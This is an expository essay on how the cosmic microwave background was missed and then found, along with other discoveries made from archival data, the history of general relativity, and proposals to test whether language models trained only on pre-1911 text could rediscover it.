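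### Why a hot early universe predicts it

Galaxies are moving apart, so the matter in them was once closer together and hotter. *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (Dicke, Peebles, Roll and colleagues, 1965) explains why a universe that was once hotter and denser would be full of radiation. Above about 10 billion kelvin, there are so many electrons and positrons (the electrons' positively charged counterparts) that light cannot travel far before something absorbs it. Light and matter quickly reach the same temperature, whatever happened earlier, and the light takes on the spectrum that Planck had found for hot bodies.

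Expansion cools this radiation but keeps the shape of its spectrum. In Planck's formula, the average number of photons (particles of light) in each vibration depends only on the frequency divided by the temperature. If the universe doubles in size, every wavelength doubles and every frequency halves. The number of photons in each vibration stays the same, so the formula still holds with half the temperature. The radiation last interacted strongly with matter at about 3,000 kelvin, when electrons and nuclei combined into atoms. The universe has since expanded by a factor of about 1,100, cooling the radiation to 2.7 kelvin.

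In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted a present temperature of 5 kelvin. They worked with George Gamow, who was trying to explain the chemical elements by nuclear reactions in the first minutes of the expansion. Those reactions require a certain temperature and density of matter. As the universe expands, the temperature falls in proportion to its size and the density in proportion to the cube of its size, so:

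T(now) = T(then) × [density(now) / density(then)]^(1/3)

If matter had a density of 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre when the temperature was 600 million kelvin, and its average density is now 10⁻³⁰, the radiation should now be at 6 kelvin. Nobody knew the present density well, so Ratra and Vogeley consider it partly a coincidence that Alpher and Herman came so close to the measured temperature. According to *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, a review of the subject, the group's estimates over the next decade ranged from 3 to 50 kelvin.

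### Cyanogen between the stars

The first measurement of the cosmic microwave background came before its prediction. Walter Adams and Theodore Dunham had found faint dark lines that gas between the stars produces in starlight. In 1940 Andrew McKellar, an astronomer in British Columbia, identified one of them as a line of cyanogen, a molecule of one carbon and one nitrogen atom. He predicted a second, fainter line nearby, and Adams found it in the light of the star ζ Ophiuchi.

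McKellar used the two lines as a thermometer. A molecule can rotate only at certain energies, and the two lines come from molecules in different states of rotation:

1. Molecules that are not rotating produce the stronger line, at 3,874.6 ångströms. Molecules in the next state produce the fainter one, at 3,874.0 ångströms.
2. A molecule moves between these states by absorbing or emitting radiation with a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres. That energy, divided by Boltzmann's constant k, is equivalent to 5.45 kelvin.
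3. The higher state has three versions with the same energy, so at temperature T the ratio of rotating to non-rotating molecules is 3e^(−5.45/T).
4. Each rotating molecule absorbs two-thirds as strongly in its line as a non-rotating one does in the other. The fainter line's strength, as a fraction of the stronger line's, is therefore r = 2e^(−5.45/T), which gives T = 5.45 / ln(2/r).

| Strength of the fainter line (r) | Temperature |
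|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.8 K |
| 1/5 | 2.4 K |
| 1/4 | 2.6 K |
| 1/3 | 3.0 K |
| 1/2 | 3.9 K |

In 1941 McKellar calculated a temperature of 2.3 kelvin from the relative strengths of two interstellar cyanogen lines. Clauser's thesis, *Measurement of the Cosmic Microwave Background by Optical Observations of Interstellar Molecules*, calls this result crude because Adams had only estimated the line strengths by eye. But the temperature depends on the logarithm of their ratio, so even large errors in the ratio have a limited effect. HyperPhysics' *Spectrum of Cyanogen, CN* puts the fainter line at about a quarter of the strength of the other. An estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction would still have given a temperature between 2.0 and 3.9 kelvin.

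McKellar attached little importance to the figure of 2.3 kelvin. A year earlier he had doubted whether the temperature of such empty space "has any meaning". Gerhard Herzberg, a leading authority on molecular spectra, repeated the figure in a textbook and added that it had "only a very restricted meaning".

Herzberg's caution was reasonable, because the figure describes only how the molecules divide between two states, and collisions with other particles could also have set them rotating. But the fainter line still needed an explanation. Wright points out in *A Century of Cosmology* that gas between the stars is so thin that its molecules should spend almost all their time in the lowest state.

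The cyanogen lines also set an upper limit on any radiation left over from a hot early universe, because collisions can add to the effect of radiation but are unlikely to cancel it. Alpher and Herman had predicted 5 kelvin, a temperature at which the fainter line would have been two-thirds as strong as the other. The limit did not rule out their theory, because a present density of matter about ten times lower would have reduced their prediction to 2.3 kelvin by the cube-root formula. Ratra and Vogeley say that the British astronomer Fred Hoyle came close to explaining McKellar's result correctly, but nobody published the connection before 1965.

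### Unexplained noise in radio receivers

Radio engineers express the noise in a receiver as the temperature of a resistor that would produce the same power. The amplifier, the cables, the air and the ground all contribute noise, and the engineers compare the measured total with the sum of these contributions.

In 1959 a Bell Laboratories team built a receiver with a total noise of 18.5 kelvin, more than they had expected. In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson (1978) identifies two errors in how they accounted for this noise. They had attributed 2 kelvin to radiation from the ground entering the back of the antenna, but that kind of antenna picks up less than 0.05 kelvin from the ground. They had also overestimated the amplifier's noise by about 1 kelvin. Together, these overestimates hid about 3 kelvin of unexplained noise.

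Edward Ohm, a member of that team, found a similar excess in 1961 with another Bell Laboratories antenna, which received signals bounced off the Echo satellite. The measured total was 22.2 ± 2.2 kelvin, while the components added up to 18.9 ± 3.0, a difference of 3.3. Ohm concluded that the true total lay where the two ranges overlap, between 20 and 21.9 kelvin, in effect treating the difference as measurement error.

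That was a fair reading of his data. If both ranges are treated as ordinary standard errors, the uncertainty in the difference is √(2.2² + 3.0²) = 3.7 kelvin. An excess of 3.3 kelvin favours a background of 2.7 kelvin over no background by only about 1.5 to 1. Tigran Shmaonov also detected the radiation at the Pulkovo Observatory in the Soviet Union, several years before Penzias and Wilson, according to *Nearly forgotten results in development of physical cosmology* (2025). He did not connect it with the early universe either.

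In 1964 two Soviet theorists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, calculated the spectrum of the leftover radiation and searched published measurements for it, including Ohm's. But they misunderstood his paper. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) says they mistranslated it and attributed the excess to the atmosphere. The following year their colleague Yakov Zel'dovich argued from the same paper that the radiation must be colder than 1 kelvin, which he thought ruled out a hot early universe.

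### Penzias and Wilson's measurement

Penzias and Wilson took over Ohm's antenna in 1963 for radio astronomy. Wilson wanted to measure faint radio waves from a halo around our galaxy, so he needed to know exactly how much noise came from everything else. To check the equipment, they began at a wavelength of 7.35 centimetres, where they expected almost no signal from the halo.

Penzias and Wilson added a switch that connected their amplifier either to the antenna or to a reference source cooled by liquid helium. The amplifier's own noise was the same in both positions, so it cancelled out when they compared the two readings. Earlier teams had measured only the noise of the whole system, so an excess could have come from any part of it. Penzias and Wilson could tell that their excess came from the antenna or the sky. In their first clear record, the noise from the antenna was about 7.5 kelvin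 instead of the 3.3 they had expected.

Penzias and Wilson then worked through the possible causes:

- **The atmosphere.** An antenna tilted towards the horizon looks through more air. The change in noise as they tilted it gave an atmospheric contribution of 2.3 kelvin straight up, as expected.
- **Human interference.** Pointing the antenna at New York City made no unusual difference.
- **The galaxy.** Extrapolating from longer wavelengths gave only about 0.02 kelvin away from the Milky Way.
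- **The antenna.** They removed two pigeons and their droppings and put aluminium tape over the riveted joints. The noise hardly changed.
- **The solar system and a nuclear test.** A source in the solar system would have changed position over the year. Particles left in space by a high-altitude explosion in 1962 would have become fewer. The excess stayed constant.

Penzias and Wilson's final total was 6.7 kelvin. Subtracting 2.3 for the atmosphere and 0.9 for antenna losses and radiation from the ground left an excess of 3.5, with an uncertainty of 1.0. That uncertainty is the sum of the largest likely errors from each source. Even if it is treated as an ordinary standard error, the excess favours a background of 2.7 kelvin over none by more than 300 to 1.

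Penzias mentioned the noise to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard of work by James Peebles in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Dicke favoured the theory that the universe repeatedly expands and collapses. Each collapse would have to be hot enough to break heavy elements back down into hydrogen, and he realised that radiation from the hot phase might still be detectable. His group was already building a receiver to look for it. According to *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), the group did not know about Alpher and Herman's prediction.

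The Princeton group identified the excess as radiation from the early universe, though it was colder than they had expected. An early draft by Peebles gave a minimum of 10 kelvin. In their published letter, Dicke and his colleagues calculated that 3.5 kelvin would imply a present density of matter about one-twentieth of astronomers' estimate for galaxies alone, because at a higher density too much hydrogen would have turned into helium. They thought the astronomers' estimate was too unreliable to rule out their explanation. Later calculations of light-element abundances agree well with both the radiation and the observed abundances.

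Measuring the temperature at one wavelength could not show that the radiation was thermal. Penzias and Wilson compared their result with a survey at 74 centimetres, where the coldest part of the sky was at 16 kelvin. Between the two wavelengths, the background temperature could therefore rise no faster than the wavelength to the power 0.7. For known radio sources, the temperature rose as the wavelength to a power between 2 and 3, so they could not explain the background. By mid-1966 other teams had measured 3.0 ± 0.5 kelvin at 3.2 centimetres and 2.8 ± 0.6 kelvin at 20.7 centimetres. In the 1990s the COBE satellite's measurements gave 2.725 ± 0.002 kelvin and showed no departure from Planck's formula for thermal radiation.

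### The cyanogen lines read again

Soon after the discovery, George Field, Iosif Shklovsky and Patrick Thaddeus each realised that the radiation explained the old cyanogen lines. Field and John Hitchcock measured existing photographs of ζ Ophiuchi and obtained a temperature of 3.22 ± 0.15 kelvin, while Thaddeus and John Clauser obtained 3.75 ± 0.50 kelvin for the same star. Cyanogen is excited by radiation at 2.64 millimetres, close to the peak of a 3-kelvin spectrum. The atmosphere makes radiation at that wavelength difficult to measure directly from the ground, but astronomers could test for it using the cyanogen lines.

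*The black-body universe*, a 1966 report in *Physics Today*, describes the main alternative to radiation, which was that collisions with protons could have excited the cyanogen if it lay in clouds of ionised hydrogen. Field and Hitchcock had also found a cyanogen temperature of 3.0 ± 0.6 kelvin in front of a second star, ζ Persei. Collisions would have produced the same temperature there only if both clouds had the same density, while radiation filling all of space should excite cyanogen equally everywhere. Astronomers later searched for emission from the cyanogen, and *Cosmic background radiation temperature at 2.64 millimeters* reports that local causes could raise its temperature by no more than about 0.03 kelvin.

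McKellar's result could therefore have supported the inference that the cosmic microwave background existed from 1948, when Alpher and Herman gave a reason to expect it. The result was not enough on its own, because collisions might have excited the molecules instead. Astronomers could have tested that possibility without a better radio receiver, by measuring the same two lines in the spectra of other stars. Ohm's data were too uncertain for even a well-informed reader to detect the radiation. At most, a reader who knew the theory could have seen that an excess of about 3 kelvin was worth measuring properly, which Doroshkevich and Novikov missed.

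### Neptune in Galileo's notebooks

People searching an archive today can use knowledge that those who collected the data did not have. Charles Kowal, an American astronomer, looked for early sightings of Neptune because of a puzzle about its orbit. In 1795, half a century before Neptune's discovery, the French astronomer Lalande had recorded a position for it that differed from the calculated one by 7 seconds of arc, according to *Galileo's observations of Neptune*, a paper in Nature. Older sightings might have shown whether Lalande had made an error.

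In 1979 Kowal learned from a list of occasions when one planet had passed in front of another that Jupiter had covered Neptune in January 1613, when Galileo was regularly drawing Jupiter and its moons. Kowal writes in *Galileo's Observations of Neptune* that he calculated the positions of both planets for each day of that winter and compared them with the drawings. On 28 December 1612 Galileo had marked a "fixed star" where the star catalogue lists none but Neptune should have been. On 28 January 1613 he drew two stars near Jupiter, one of which was Neptune, and noted that they had seemed farther apart the night before.

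Galileo had therefore recorded the planet's motion, the one sign that it was not a star. Historians studied the notebooks for centuries without noticing this, but they had no particular reason to check his background stars, while Kowal knew which nights to check and where Neptune would be.

The discovery did not solve the puzzle about the orbit. Galileo had not given the scale of the drawing with the two stars. Kowal and the historian Stillman Drake guessed the scale, but the resulting position would have put Neptune outside the plane of its known orbit.

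### A volcanic vent on Venus

NASA's Magellan spacecraft mapped Venus by radar between 1990 and 1992, covering some areas two or three times. For years, most researchers could not easily compare the images. The data came on CD-ROMs, and ordinary computers could load only a small piece of the surface at a time, according to The Planetary Society's *Scientists spot possible signs of active volcanism on Venus*.

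Robert Herrick chose areas where volcanic activity seemed likely and searched the overlapping images by eye. With Scott Hensley, he reported one change in *Surface changes observed on a Venusian volcano during the Magellan mission* (2023). Between February and October 1991, a vent on the volcano Maat Mons had grown from 2.2 to 4.0 square kilometres and changed from circular to irregular.

Magellan had imaged the vent from different angles, which can make an unchanged landscape look different. Herrick and Hensley therefore simulated how various shapes of vent, including ones produced by landslides, would appear in the radar images. Only a couple of the simulations matched the real images, and the researchers concluded that an eruption was the most likely cause. They were less sure about what looked like new lava flows below the vent, because the flows might have been present but invisible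 in the first image.

The shape of the vent is good evidence of recent activity. But Physics Today's *Old data show new evidence for Venusian volcanism* notes that one changed feature is little evidence of how common eruptions are. Magellan's images cover too short a period to determine this.

### A radio burst and some microwave ovens

*A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (Duncan Lorimer and colleagues, 2007) reported a burst of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second. The Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded it on 24 August 2001, during a survey of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. McLaughlin, Lorimer and Bailes recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (2024) that astronomers had already searched these data thoroughly for pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses. Those searches combine many pulses to bring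 out a repeating signal, so a single burst can disappear in the average. Lorimer's team looked for individual pulses instead.

The burst's low frequencies arrived after its high ones. Free electrons in space delay radio waves in this way, and the delay in milliseconds between two frequencies, in gigahertz, is:

4.15 × DM × (1/ν₁² − 1/ν₂²)

The dispersion measure gives the total number of electrons along the path. For this burst it was 375 in astronomers' usual units, which implies a delay of about 230 milliseconds between 1.5 and 1.3 gigahertz. Our galaxy has too few electrons in that direction to explain a value that large. *A search for dispersed radio bursts in archival Parkes Multibeam Pulsar* (2012) gives an estimated distance of 500 to 1,000 megaparsecs, or roughly 1.6 to 3.3 billion light years.

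For several years nobody found another burst like it. In 2011 Sarah Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues searched other Parkes archives and found signals with a similar sweep in frequency that clearly came from nearby. The telescope's receiver covers 13 patches of sky at once. A distant source should appear in only one or a few neighbouring patches, as the 2001 burst had, but the new signals, called perytons, appeared across the receiver.

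The 2001 burst's slow sweep from high to low frequencies had strongly favoured a distant source, because interference on the ground seemed very unlikely to produce such a sweep. Perytons weakened that evidence, because they had a similar sweep but came from something local. *Perytons and their Possible Sources* (2014) lists 20 detections at two observatories, only one of them at night, which suggested that human activity was the cause. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (2015) identifies microwave ovens as the likely source.

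In 2013, a new survey settled the main question by finding more bursts. According to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), they resembled the 2001 burst and implied that such bursts occur all over the sky. Archived data had provided the first example, but a single event could not show how often bursts occur or rule out every local cause.

### Connecting separate literatures

Published papers can also serve as an archive. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He had not collected any medical data. His method, now called literature-based discovery, connects two groups of papers that do not refer to each other:

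1. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and reduces the tightening of blood vessels.
2. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported problems with the same three things.
3. Fish oil might therefore relieve the syndrome.

About 1,000 articles covered fish oil and 2,000 covered Raynaud's syndrome, so roughly two million pairs could have suggested the connection. Any doctor with a good library had access to both groups, but specialists in one subject had little reason to read about the other.

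Only an intervention could test Swanson's hypothesis, because thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause of it, in which case thinning the blood would not help. In a 1989 letter, Swanson reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. They concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay the closing of the blood vessels. The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but it gave Swanson's idea its first direct support, which the literature could not have supplied.

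## General relativity, and language models trained only on old texts

Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of a force. When he completed it in November 1915, most of the measurements and mathematics he needed had been in print for years. AI researchers have recently proposed testing whether a language model trained only on text written by 1911 could also discover the theory.

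### What Einstein had in 1911

Einstein's special relativity, from 1905, holds that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. It implies that no influence can travel faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, so the two theories conflicted even where both agreed with observation.

Physicists also knew that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which uses the history of general relativity to argue about AI, reports that Newton's pendulum test confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand and that Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows the two masses to be equal but does not explain why they are.

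One observation did not fit Newton's law. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward by about 574 seconds of arc a century. The pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of these. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859.

Finally, mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Bernhard Riemann had introduced this geometry in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned it into a practical method of calculation by 1901. Einstein did not yet know how to use it in 1911.

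### From the falling observer to the field equations

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He developed this into the equivalence principle, which says that within a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration. If a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space lets go of several objects from the same height, the floor reaches them all at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, inertial and gravitational mass must be equal.

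The principle also has consequences that nobody had observed. A ray of light crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve towards the floor, so gravity should bend light. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (0.87 with modern values).

In 1912 Einstein turned to the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who showed him Riemann's geometry. They came very close to the right equations, but a mistaken assumption about weak, constant gravitational fields led them to conclude that the equations would not reduce to Newton's law there. They published different equations in 1913. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used these to calculate the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion and got 18 seconds of arc a century instead of 43.

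Einstein kept the 1913 theory for two more years anyway. Zahavy lists three reasons why he gave it up in 1915: it failed for Mercury, it could not account for rotation, and his argument that the equations were the only possible ones turned out to be flawed. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, was working on the same problem. Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks that November, and the last contained the final equations:

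R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time. On the right, T_ik describes the energy, momentum and pressure of whatever is present, and κ is a constant that Newton's law fixes. The indices i and k each run over the four dimensions, and ten of the resulting equations are distinct.

### Mercury's advance

Einstein announced the Mercury result on 18 November, a week before he had the final equations. The version he was using differed from them only where matter is present, and Mercury moves through nearly empty space. For a planet with mean distance *a*, period T and eccentricity *e*, the perihelion advances in each orbit by an angle, in radians, of:

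24π³a² / [T²c²(1 − e²)]

1. For Mercury, *a* is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres, T is 7.60 × 10⁶ seconds (88 days) and *e* is 0.2056. The speed of light, c, is 3.00 × 10⁸ metres a second.
2. These give 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about 0.104 seconds of arc, per orbit.
3. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 seconds of arc.

Astronomers had known all four numbers for decades, and Einstein could not adjust any of them. But he also knew the answer before he began, and he dropped his 1913 theory partly because it failed to produce that answer. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a column by a theoretical physicist, calls the result a very good "postdiction". That seems right, because Mercury helped Einstein choose between sets of equations, but once he had chosen, the answer followed with nothing left to adjust.

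### Rival theories and the 1919 eclipse

Le Verrier thought an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, later called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Similar reasoning had led him to Neptune, so this was a sensible guess. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without success. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed instead that the pull came from clouds of dust near the Sun, and he could choose their density to fit the observations.

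In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ radians per orbit. Setting this equal to Mercury's unexplained advance of 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit gives a power of 2.00000016. The same power would apply to the Moon. Because the Moon circles the Earth 1,337 times a century, the nearest point of its orbit would move by an extra 138 seconds of arc per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion were accurate enough to rule out this extra motion.

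The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a more serious rival theory of gravity between 1912 and 1914. It agreed with special relativity and had all bodies falling at the same rate. It predicted that Mercury's perihelion would move backwards by 7 seconds of arc a century, but a defender could have attributed the difference from the observed motion to Seeliger's dust. In 1914 Nordström's theory, Newton's theory and Einstein's 1913 theory could all fit the astronomical record if dust was assumed, though Einstein's needed rather less of it.

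The theories disagreed about starlight passing the edge of the Sun:

| Theory | Mercury's extra advance (seconds of arc a century) | Bending of starlight (seconds of arc) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0, or 0.87 if light falls like matter |
| Newton with Vulcan or dust | 43, by adjustment | 0 or 0.87 |
| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |

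Astronomers can see stars beside the Sun only during a total eclipse. A German expedition went to Russia for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned its members. If they had succeeded, their measurements would have contradicted Einstein, who was still predicting a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds.

In May 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to Brazil and to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. The best plates from Brazil gave 1.98 seconds of arc and those from Príncipe 1.61, both much closer to 1.75 than to 0.87. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, but its images were blurred and the astronomers gave them little weight. That decision looks sound, because a 1979 remeasurement of the blurred plates gave 1.55.

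The eclipse tested a prediction that Einstein had made before anyone knew the answer. It also ruled out theories that could have explained Mercury's orbit by adding dust, since dust can pull on Mercury without doubling the bending of light.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about how little data a reasoner needs. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He did not say that it would have proved the theory, or even that it would prefer it to Newton's.

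It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, since two show only a speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly GM/(Rc²), where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. This is about 7 parts in 10 billion, which would move the apple by less than a tenth of the width of an atom. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore 1 for any webcam footage of the apple.

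In a long criticism of the claim, the blogger titotal pointed out that the frames don't even support Newton's law. The apple falls about two centimetres, and over that distance an inverse-square force changes by about 7 parts in a billion, so the frames give no sign that gravity varies with distance. A rule that things fall with constant acceleration would explain them just as well. titotal also simulated pictures of an apple and a blade of grass without using either theory of gravity, and asked how a computer could tell that its pictures came from a world with different laws.

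Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a real photograph contains much more than a drawing of an apple. It may hold megabytes of data, including shadows that show where the light comes from. They also argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because both depend on chemistry. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour values at each point, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. This is a strong answer, since even astronomers with full spectra needed laboratory measurements to read them.

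Another dispute is about which theory is simpler. titotal thought Newton's law was plainly simpler because it uses fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. Defenders of the claim said ease of computation is the wrong measure. Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone who already knows the mathematics of curved space, and Newton's law seems short partly because people take flat space for granted. titotal accepted that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including special relativity, but three pictures of an apple provide no evidence for special relativity.

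The reasoner needs a law of gravity and a description of how the camera, the light, the planet and the apple produce the images. One defender guessed that all this might fit into about a megabyte, an amount of data that a few images could supply. Another commenter thought that an ideal reasoner would save space by choosing a more complicated law of physics that needed less explanation of the camera, but nobody has done the calculation.

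Whether Yudkowsky's claim is true depends largely on what it means to consider a hypothesis. One way to formalise simplicity is to halve a theory's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If general relativity needed 100 more bits than constant acceleration (a figure invented for this example), the prior odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to 1, and three frames would not change them. A reasoner with enough computing power could still include general relativity in a list of every short theory, and the claim may be true in this weak sense. But the reasoner could have made that list from mathematics alone, before it saw the apple, and the frames add nothing that favours general relativity.

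### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that starts with far more information. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects a system to pass within the next decade.

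The choice of 1911 matters because Einstein had by then published the equivalence principle and used it to predict the bending of light. A system with a 1911 cutoff could read about the idea that started general relativity, but would have to supply the geometry and the equations. With a 1906 cutoff, it would also have to think of the equivalence principle.

Five researchers in Canada, Denmark, Israel and the United States published a more elaborate version in May 2026. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough and collect everything known before it. The system could request experimental results, and the committee would supply any that people at the time could have obtained. It would pass if it produced a theory equivalent to the historical one, or better.

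This version no longer tests what a reasoner can do with a fixed dataset. Einstein had to find the mistake in his 1913 theory without a measurement of how much starlight bends during an eclipse. A system that had arrived at the same theory could request that measurement, which would show that the theory was wrong.

### Models with a historical cutoff

Hassabis's test requires a language model with an early knowledge cutoff, meaning that its training text includes nothing written after a certain early date. An ordinary model is unsuitable because its training text describes general relativity many times. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, mention one recent attempt at this kind of test, called Machina Mirabilis. The available models are still weak, which limits what any such attempt can show.

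Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with others, including Michael Hla's GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built. One of their tests was a set of difficult school science questions. In another, they described historical events and asked for the year and further details. A modern model, Qwen3-4B, appears for comparison:

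| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Science questions correct | Events before the cutoff identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% | not tested |

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The modern wording puts models trained on old texts at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent. Even so, a model that can barely answer school science questions has little chance of deriving general relativity.

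Old text is also scarce. TypewriterLM's corpus contains 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 300 times as many. Almost 98 per cent of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and a collection of Royal Society papers makes up only 0.13 per cent. Einstein and Riemann published in German, so an English corpus omits most of the papers that a physicist in 1911 would have needed.

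If one of these models failed to find general relativity, that would therefore be very weak evidence about whether a much better model could succeed with the same cutoff. The weaker model would almost certainly fail either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Researchers could improve the test by adding other languages and more scientific journals to the training data, although the supply of old text is finite.

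### Keeping later knowledge out

A success would be informative only if nothing about relativity had leaked into the training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later text can slip in when an old book is reissued with a new preface or a library records the wrong date. Talkie's developers built a filter to catch such cases, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War still got into the model. Talkie would not suit Hassabis's test in any case, because its training cutoff came 15 years after general relativity.

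Luo and colleagues checked for leakage in two ways. They measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events from around their cutoffs onwards, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. They also asked the models about events after the cutoff. TypewriterLM's answers contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both leaks to journals that the library had dated by their first issue, which let later volumes through the filter.

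Under the strict standard, which required the right year as well as correct details, TypewriterLM identified only about 1 of 1,168 later events. But it identified only 6.2 per cent of earlier events, so it would also miss most later events that had leaked into its corpus. If it identifies leaked events at the same rate, its corpus may cover between 1 and 2 per cent of the later events. That much leakage would hardly matter for many historical questions, but one article on curved space could spoil a test about general relativity.

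Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to answer questions. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written, and Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. Luo and colleagues avoided much of the problem by building TypewriterLM's training answers from pre-1913 passages, using only words from the passage and from a short list of common words. However, modern models wrote some of the questions.

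The people running the test could leak the answer too. If a model proposed thousands of theories and a modern physicist picked the one that resembled Einstein's, the physicist would have done an important part of the discovery.

### Whether a language model could make the leap

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, however much text they were trained on. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in many observations, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and deduction but "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that Einstein used.

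Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. A system that tried to reduce its errors would have found only Mercury's orbit to improve, and it might have done that by adding an extra planet, Vulcan. He also cites the transformers that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. Deduction could not supply the equivalence principle either, because the principle is one of the theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks Einstein found it by imagining what a falling person would feel. He suggests that AI systems will need simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

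The history gives some grounds for doubting this, because the evidence, though thin, was stronger than Zahavy allows. In Newton's theory, the two kinds of mass could have differed from one material to another, so their equality to one part in a billion was striking and needed an explanation. Special relativity also conflicted with Newton's assumption that gravity acts instantly, and Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice that conflict by searching the literature. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. Since the equivalence principle was in print before 1911, his argument doesn't rule out a model passing Hassabis's version of the test.

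It is harder to settle whether a reasoner needs bodily experience to think of the equivalence principle. Einstein said that words played little part in his thinking. But the argument about the box takes only a few sentences to write down, and many people have described falling. Zahavy argues from history and philosophy, and reports no experiment in which a language model attempted this step and failed.

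Shalyt and colleagues agree that Einstein began from principles instead of data about Mercury, and they know of no AI system that has successfully introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. But they disagree about the reason. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, and point to recent results in mathematics such as an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. They think new ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which ones deserve years of work. Researchers rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people find plausible, which discourages the models from holding on to an unpopular idea as Einstein did.

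This explanation fits the years from 1912 to 1915 better than Zahavy's does. Einstein and Grossmann had nearly the right equations in their notes and rejected them by mistake, so at that point they lacked a reliable way to check a promising idea. Software that manipulates equations exactly might have caught the error, and Shalyt and colleagues want AI systems to use such tools.

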